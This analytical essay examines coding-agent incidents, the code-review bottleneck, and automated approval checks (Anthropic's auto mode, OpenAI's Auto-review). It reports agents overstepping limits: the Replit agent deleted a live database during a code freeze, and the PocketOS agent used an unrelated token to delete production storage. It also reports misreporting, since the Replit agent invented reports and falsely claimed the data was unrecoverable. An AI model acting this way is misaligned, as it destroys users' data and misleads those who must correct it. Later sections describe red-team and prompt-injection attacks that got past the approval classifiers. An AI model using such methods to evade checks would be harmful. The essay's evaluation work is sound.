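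Agents succeed even less often on paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the agent succeeds if its version is at least as good. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* (2026) that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder identifies the July leader as Anthropic's Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

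That is more than a sixfold improvement in nine months, but the best agent still failed on about five projects in six. Length is only one possible reason. An agent that can't judge whether a 3D model looks right may fail on a small project as easily as on a large one. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

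### What this explains about buyers

Compounding errors help explain why most of the company-built agents in Pan and colleagues' survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes ten steps about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%, so a team with a less reliable agent has reason to stop it even sooner. Compounding errors are also a reason to give a coding agent several small, testable jobs instead of one large one.

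The higher failure rate on longer tasks does not explain why so many developers removed permission prompts. A developer approving a single command can rarely tell whether the job is on course, so removing the prompts may have little effect on how often the agent finishes.

Success rates are also a poor measure of the risk of a destructive action. Suppose one tool call in 100,000 deletes data that nobody can restore. A job of 100 calls then has a 0.1% chance of causing such a loss, which is too small to noticeably change the success rate. If the agent deleted the data but still completed its task, a benchmark that examined only the finished work would even count the run as a success. But a company that runs 10,000 of these jobs a month should expect about ten losses. A check after each block would come too late, and a retry would not bring the data back. To prevent the loss, the company has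 to keep the agent away from the data or stop the command before it runs.

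## Coding failures that brought back human review

In three well-documented cases between July 2025 and April 2026, nobody had taken either precaution, and a coding agent deleted a live system or live data. The companies that ran those systems then added safeguards. Some require a person's approval, while others limit what an agent can reach or let people undo its actions. Meanwhile, human approval has become harder to provide because agents write more code than people have time to read.

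### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The app was meant to be a front end (the part of a program that people see and click on) for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reposts a press account, he built the app entirely on Replit and kept the data there. The agent that wrote the code could therefore also change the live records.

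Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing until he lifted it. It also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the database. He also accused it of covering up the loss with invented reports and user data.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that restores an app, including its database, to an earlier state, and Replit did recover the data. A user who believes an agent's account of the damage may give up on data that still exists.

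Replit then separated development databases from production databases. An agent working on an app now uses a development copy, which it can still damage without affecting the people who use the finished app.

Replit does not seem to have disputed the deletion, and Tom's Hardware reported that its chief executive apologised. However, most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) presents them as his claims. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

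### Kiro and the AWS interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system without anyone stepping in. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours.

AWS employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers operating them. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for the change made in that incident, but this time they did not. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A permission prompt goes to the engineer already running the agent, so it would not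 have replaced the second person's approval.

The small interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and that computing, storage and databases kept working. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that this review was not mandatory before. Both accounts can be true if engineers usually got a second approval but no software required it.

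Amazon blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer too many permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon is right about the permissions, but they don't explain why the agent deleted the environment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve issues alone.

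The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### The store outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one of about six hours in which customers could not check out or see prices. In at least one of the four, the mistake was made by an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, not by an agent acting on its own. Amazon says this was the only incident that involved AI tools, that AI-written code caused none of the four, and that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

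Press reports suggested a larger role for AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document, prepared for a meeting, had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The reference was deleted before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the store's technology, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

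Accounts differ on what Amazon required of its engineers afterwards. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that they did not need this sign-off. It also denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools.

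NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important systems. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. Amazon's denial could be consistent with this report, since the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. The denial conflicts with the sign-off rule unless Treadwell's note described a plan that Amazon dropped or never carried out. Amazon probably tightened review of its main retail systems that spring, with AI as one of several reasons.

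Having a second engineer review the proposed change might not have prevented the wiki incident, because that engineer would have needed to know that the page behind the advice was out of date.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments and to track their vehicles. An AI agent deleted the company's data on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

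The agent had a login problem and decided to solve it by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and had not realised that it worked for everything in his Railway account.

The agent deleted the volume that held the live database. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation. The model later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

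PocketOS's backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it, leaving only a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

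Railway eventually recovered everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's response to the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane's post is therefore out of date on the permanent loss, but his customers did lose a working day, probably one of their busiest.

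Users could already undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website within 48 hours, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same window for deletions made through its API. Railway now also delays deleting the backups.

Railway's documentation describes a stricter check on a related action, deleting files from a volume. The command does not run when an AI agent calls it, so a person has to run it (Railway). This human checkpoint covers only that one command in Railway's own program, and the PocketOS agent bypassed the program by sending its request straight to the API. The 48-hour delay protects a volume whether the request goes through the program or straight to the API.

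Crane wrote that customers could not limit tokens at all. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but admitted that the steps for creating a token had not made this choice clear. Those tokens limit where a program can act but not necessarily what it can do there, so a token for the PocketOS project might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's database. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

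Crane also blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails that did not work. The Daily WTF put more of the blame on PocketOS for running the agent without strict supervision. It pointed out that tools such as Railway's require approval before each action, but users can turn this off by adding the tool to a trusted list. Cursor, PocketOS and Railway could each have made the accident less likely.

### Written instructions and unlimited access

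At both Replit and PocketOS, the agent had access to live data that it didn't need for its task, and the main safeguard was a written instruction. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Crane's project had its own safety rules in addition to Cursor's standard instructions to the model.

Such rules also leave the model to decide what they cover. The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is destructive but is not a Git command. A careful engineer would see that the rule's purpose covers both, and so did the model when Crane asked it afterwards. A token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the request however the model interpreted the rule.

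The Kiro case only partly fits this explanation. The agent had too much access, but the safeguard that failed was a second person's approval, which engineers could apparently skip. In the store incident, an engineer acted on bad advice, so restricting the AI tool's permissions would have made no difference.

Restrictions enforced by software can fail too, even though users have good reason to trust them more than an instruction in a prompt. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

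The checks that companies reportedly added after each incident were of two kinds.

| Incident | New check | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate development and production databases | Technical limit |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Mandatory peer review for production access | Human approval |
| Amazon's store, March 2026 | Two reviews of each change to 335 systems for 90 days, as Business Insider reported | Human approval |
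| Amazon's store, March 2026 | Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, as the Financial Times reported and Amazon denies | Human approval |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 48 hours to undo a deletion through Railway's API | Technical limit |

Replit and Railway have too many outside customers for employees to approve every change those customers make. Amazon was protecting its own systems, and its employees could review each other's work. It may also have added technical limits, since it mentions "numerous safeguards" after the Kiro incident without listing them all.

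Human approval works best when the reviewer can immediately see what is wrong. An engineer asked to approve deleting and recreating a live environment would probably have refused. The undo period doesn't require anyone to judge the action beforehand, but someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, and the service may be down until they do.

AI developers' own agents also reached outside systems during tests and training in 2026, and the developers paused some of that work.

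Companies do most of the work on a technical limit when they build it, but human approval takes staff time for every change. That becomes a problem when agents multiply the number of changes.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

If a team can review 100 pull requests a week and receives 120, its backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, a new pull request waits two weeks for its turn. The team can let the queue grow, spend less time on each review, or hand some of the reviewing to software.

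*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that faced this choice. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced a target of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit engineers' token use.

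The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each adopter's output before and after starting to use AI. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters had already submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues. To allow for changes that affected everyone, the researchers subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. They excluded people with fewer than three active months, which left 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

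Their basic model is

log(y_it) = α_i + β₁ Adopted_it + β₂ Post_t + ε_it

where y is the number of pull requests that developer i submitted in month t, and α is that developer's normal level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI, Post is 1 after the announcement, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. A β₁ of 0.11 would mean that using AI raised a developer's output by about 12%.

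Very little changed when the target was announced, but ten months later, in April 2026, the company had nearly doubled its output. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began to use AI and kept rising with practice, reaching twice the old level after roughly nine months. With strict controls for everything else that changed from month to month, the increase was about 50%. Those controls may remove some of AI's real effect, since a better model helps all its users in the same month.

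Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. Developers also do not appear to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the additional pull requests were larger than before and a greater share of them were new features and bug fixes. The gain was greatest in newer projects and almost absent in old ones.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. A reviewer who used to spend five hours a week on ten pull requests would now have 15 minutes for each instead of 30, even though the pull requests are longer. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review. The people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

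The company presumably did not intend this when it set the target, but code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers reverted merged changes no more often than before, and later fixes did not increase. Automated reviewers may have caught most of the mistakes, or many of the earlier human comments may have prevented few faults. But these measures miss any fault that nobody has noticed yet, and agents' share of pull requests rose most steeply in the last months of the study, which left less time for faults to surface. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and they learn very little when they approve a change without reading it closely.

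He and colleagues don't claim to know the exact size of AI's effect at the company, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. They consider the company an unusually favourable case and its gains closer to an upper limit than an average. They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. An increase of that size would create less extra review work than the company had, but reviewers would still need a lot more time.

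### Do people still read agents' code?

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those written by people, which the study interprets as reviewers engaging more actively. Of the five, Devin's pull requests attracted the most discussion and Codex's the least.

Even so, people merged pull requests from all five agents faster than human ones on average. Simpler tasks may explain much of this, as the study suggests for Codex, whose pull requests were merged fastest. More comments also don't necessarily mean more human attention. At He and colleagues' company, review bots wrote about half of all comments, and a count that included bots would rise as companies automated their reviews.

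Many developers have complained publicly about the extra reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) studies articles by practitioners, including one titled "AI Code Review Is the New Bottleneck". Another, "AI Didn't Kill Code Review – You Did", seems to blame people rather than AI. People without a complaint are less likely to write an article, so these articles can't show how common the problem is.

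A company can assign reviews to its most experienced engineers, as Amazon's reported sign-off rule would have done. This makes sense for dangerous changes because senior engineers are more likely to recognise them, but it gives the most work to the people with the least spare time. He et al. cite earlier research which found that the extra output from AI already concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

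### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, covering more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a developer from the same week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the preceding 12 weeks. They used the earlier year because developers who appeared not to use AI were less likely to be using it privately then than in 2026. As a test, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the adoption.

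The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work remotely on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

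Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. In a separate estimate, agents that work alongside the developer showed the same pattern, increasing lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing a launch. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both have equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the output of a stage is

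Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort, and everything starts at 1. If agents double the code and people do no more work than before, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, to the nearest percentage point. Beyond a certain point, then, a company would gain more from helping its reviewers than from buying more code.

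The figures support this explanation but don't prove it. A team that releases a new version every month may keep to that schedule however much code it writes and put more into each version, in which case the number of releases would understate the gain. Lines of code probably overstate it, because agents can write a lot of code for a small feature. If a team has no more good ideas than before, hiring reviewers won't help it release more.

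The researchers also looked at Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome extension store, and the software download site SourceForge. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, except on SourceForge, where there was little change. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. Faster review would not have helped those apps, because they had already been released. The data can't show whether they were not good enough or people had not found them yet.

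The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses. The company in He and colleagues' paper sells directly to other businesses, and it judged its success by merged pull requests. If the pattern on GitHub also holds for its software, its customers received much less than twice as much new software.

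## Replacing the approval prompt with an automated check

A company whose engineers have too little time to review finished code has good reason not to spend that time on approving individual commands. In spring 2026, Anthropic released auto mode and OpenAI released Auto-review, settings in which a second model decides whether to approve individual actions. Both correspond roughly to level 4 on the autonomy scale. Both companies built the check largely for users who had already turned the prompts off or written rules that let almost every command through.

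### One request in auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on a developer's own computer, while others are in a repository that colleagues share. The agent listed the shared branches, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, that command would go through these steps:

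1. Claude Code compares the command with the standing rules in the user's settings. A deny rule would block it, an ask rule would bring up a permission prompt, and an allow rule would normally let it run. Suppose this user has no rule about deleting branches.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without further checks. Deleting shared branches is neither of these, so the command goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.
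3. The classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If its first answer is to block, it considers the same command again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. The classifier blocks the command. The request was vague, the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the deletion would be irreversible.
5. Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer route, such as deleting only the local branches or asking the user which shared ones to remove.

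If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. According to Anthropic, users cannot change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. When an agent runs from a script, no one is there to answer a prompt, so the blocked action does not run and Claude continues without it.

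In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that allows any Python command. For many users with such rules, switching from Manual mode to auto mode therefore added a check.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out Claude's own messages so that Claude could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of the tool calls so that instructions hidden in a web page could not reach it. A separate scan looks for such instructions in the results and warns Claude about them. Because the classifier doesn't receive the results, it can't check facts. If Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

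The classifier's hardest task is deciding what the user has agreed to. Writing "you can force-push" is not enough to let Claude run that command, which can overwrite the shared history of the code, because the user must also name the branch. In March 2026 Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and it let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), which doesn't mention overwriting anything.

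Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more interruptions. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the same actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, whose work may not resemble a typical customer's.

### From preview to default

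Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for the Team plan in the week of 23 March 2026, according to its list of that week's releases. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using the feature in isolated environments. Auto mode reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). In early June, Anthropic (2026) made it available as an opt-in feature to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

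On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on 14 August that the change had taken effect. By then Anthropic had also softened its advice on isolation. An edition of its *Choose a permission mode* documentation from after the change lists no isolation requirement for auto mode and describes a sandbox as an additional defence.

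In that edition, Enterprise plans and cloud customers still started in Manual mode. Anthropic had said it would give administrators about a month to review the change. Auto mode became the default for these customers by early November at the latest, because the current documentation says it is the default on every plan from Claude Code version 2.1.283, and Anthropic's release notes for 4 November mention a later version. Customers on older versions and organisations with Anthropic's health-privacy configuration keep the old default. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended also start in Manual mode, where Claude Code denies any action that would need approval unless the script's author has arranged for approval in advance.

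On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the check beyond coding. Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week, and Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organisations. However, Anthropic's published test results cover only Claude Code, and office-work agents take more actions that cannot be undone.

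### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside its sandbox without asking, but needs approval to go outside it, for instance to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the setting only has a second agent answer those requests instead of the user, so anything Codex does inside the sandbox still goes unreviewed.

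*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so Auto-review removed more than 99% of the interruptions.

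| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go outside the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages, project instructions, most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results |
| After repeated blocks | Permission prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

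OpenAI's reviewer reads the results of tool calls, so it can check where a job number came from, but this also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. When Anthropic gave its classifier tool results, the classifier caught fewer of the actions in which Claude had overstepped, possibly because a longer record leaves more room for the agent's own account to influence the decision.

OpenAI reports that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The denial rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which comes from real incidents. The approval rate is a useful measure of interruptions but weak evidence of safety, since users who click through their prompts will have approved some requests they should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's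 staff allowed every command that starts with "python", as Claude Code's users did.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 61% of plans. Anthropic couldn't tell from the 97% rate how many dangerous commands users miss, so it had to show people a dangerous command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The four figures below are calculated from the totals that Anthropic published.

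| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Some of the testers' drop could come from differences between them, since people who click quickly will reach 50 prompts more often than people who read each prompt.

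Having a person review the commands that auto mode let through would have stopped very few more. The testers refused six of those 116 commands, which would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, the testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own code and a bad command could not hurt them or an employer. A developer connected to a live customer database might read the prompts more carefully, but that alone would be unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Developers at work also have distractions that the testers lacked, such as deadlines.

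The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier. Anthropic tuned it to block well-known kinds of dangerous action, and somebody choosing a "clearly dangerous" command would probably choose one of those. In March, the classifier missed more of the 52 real cases, which looked like reasonable attempts to solve the user's problem. It has improved since then, so the difference between the two results isn't an exact measure of how much harder the real cases were. The 89% also doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low rate of false alarms on employees' work suggests that auto mode blocks far less harmless work than such a check would, but that rate comes from a separate test of an earlier version.

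### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared customers' sessions in May and June 2026, using ones that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session for how serious the harm was, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

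Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap remained when Anthropic raised or lowered the threshold.

This is weaker evidence than the tester study because the sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Users who chose auto mode while it was still optional may have been more experienced or had better backups. They also had newer models, since auto mode doesn't work with older ones such as Opus 4.5. Sessions with manual approval could run on any model, and an older model may do more damage however its actions are approved.

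The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so without the flagging rates they don't show which mode does less harm overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because a command can draw attention to a session even if it was blocked before doing harm. Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

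Anthropic benefits if customers accept the result. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and customers who pay by the token pay for that extra work. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, although the busiest developers may have been the first to turn it on. Anthropic would lose business if its product wrecked customers' systems, so it also has some reason to get the safety question right. But it designed the tester study and graded the sessions itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the study or the grading.

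### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic brought in two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The researchers found ways past the check, and Anthropic used a set of their successful attacks to strengthen it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had kept back. The new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

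The improvement on the attacks Apollo withheld is the useful result, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic says they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that would lead to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud.

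| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents the first row as evidence for auto mode, but the second row shows that its models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, so the test provides almost no evidence of what the classifier adds. Auto-review, by contrast, cut the success rate against OpenAI's model by more than two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figure may already have been out of date. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection instead of the vendors' products, which have further safeguards.

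The risk could still be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Each of the 72 scenarios repeats the same attack ten times, so the sample is closer to 72 attacks than to 720. A type of attack that makes up one in 50 could easily be missing from a set of that size.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but says it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation before he believes that Anthropic has solved it. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that steals the user's data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this, since the command looks like ordinary test setup.

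His preferred solution is to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. This is also the remedy suggested by the coding accidents at Replit and PocketOS, and it works even when every model involved is fooled. But Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability, and a developer can't fix a live system from inside a sandbox that blocks access to it.

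OpenAI does not promise complete protection either. Its own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees. They add that a model deliberately hiding its aims could write a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

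### What a ten-second check is worth

Whether a permission prompt is worth answering depends on how likely the action is to cause harm, how much the harm would cost, and how often the person notices. Let *p* be the chance that an action causes harm, *L* the loss, *q* the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and *c* the cost of the check. The check saves money if

q × p × L > c

Suppose one action in 2,000 causes $5,000 of harm, so the expected loss is $2.50 per action. A developer who costs $90 an hour spends ten seconds on each approval prompt, which comes to $0.25. At the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, the developer's review saves $0.34 per action, a net gain of $0.09. After 50 prompts, with the catch rate at 5%, the review saves only $0.125, half of what it costs. It breaks even at a catch rate of 10%.

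An automated check that catches 89% saves about $2.23 per action and leaves an expected loss of about $0.28. Having the developer review each action the check allows would still cost $0.25. If the developer caught 5% of what was left, as the testers did, the review would save between one and two cents per action.

With these numbers, the agent is far more dangerous than most. A developer whose agent took 200 such actions a day would expect to lose $500 a day and would soon stop using it. If harm is a hundred times rarer, the expected loss is 2.5 cents per action, while a ten-second check costs 25 cents. Permission prompts for ordinary commands therefore cost more than they save, even if the reviewer never misses anything.

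The result is different for a single risky action. Suppose a change to a live system has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and an engineer spends five minutes reviewing it, at a cost of $7.50. The expected loss is $1,000, so the review pays for itself if the engineer catches 0.75% of the bad changes. If auto mode has already checked the change and catches 89% of the bad ones, the expected loss falls to $110, and the engineer needs to catch about 7% of the bad changes it misses. The testers caught 5% of the bad actions auto mode missed, but they were clicking through prompts. An engineer with five minutes and some knowledge of the system should do better.

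The calculation leaves out the time a developer loses when a prompt breaks their concentration. Including it would make frequent prompts look even worse. The calculation also assigns no cost to false alarms, but if one action in 250 triggers a false alarm that takes a minute to resolve, the added cost is less than a cent per action.

### Where people still review

A plan is a good place for a human checkpoint because the reviewer can judge what the agent is about to do before it spends hours on it. At $90 an hour, reading a plan for two minutes costs $3. If users reject 39% of plans and each rejection saves ten minutes of later correction, worth $15, the average saving is $5.85 per plan reviewed. Ten minutes is a guess, but rejecting a plan for a large job could easily save more.

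Auto mode's defaults are inconsistent about requiring a person to review finished changes. The classifier blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved, and from approving its own. In March it also blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch, which skips the pull request. The current defaults allow that push unless its content breaks another rule. A team that wants a person to review every change therefore has to require it in the repository's settings, or add an ask rule that brings up a prompt before each push. Auto mode follows ask rules, so adding one doesn't bring back the other prompts.

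Some customers whom Anthropic presents as successes still approve some actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and verifies each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' pull requests before they are posted. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails.

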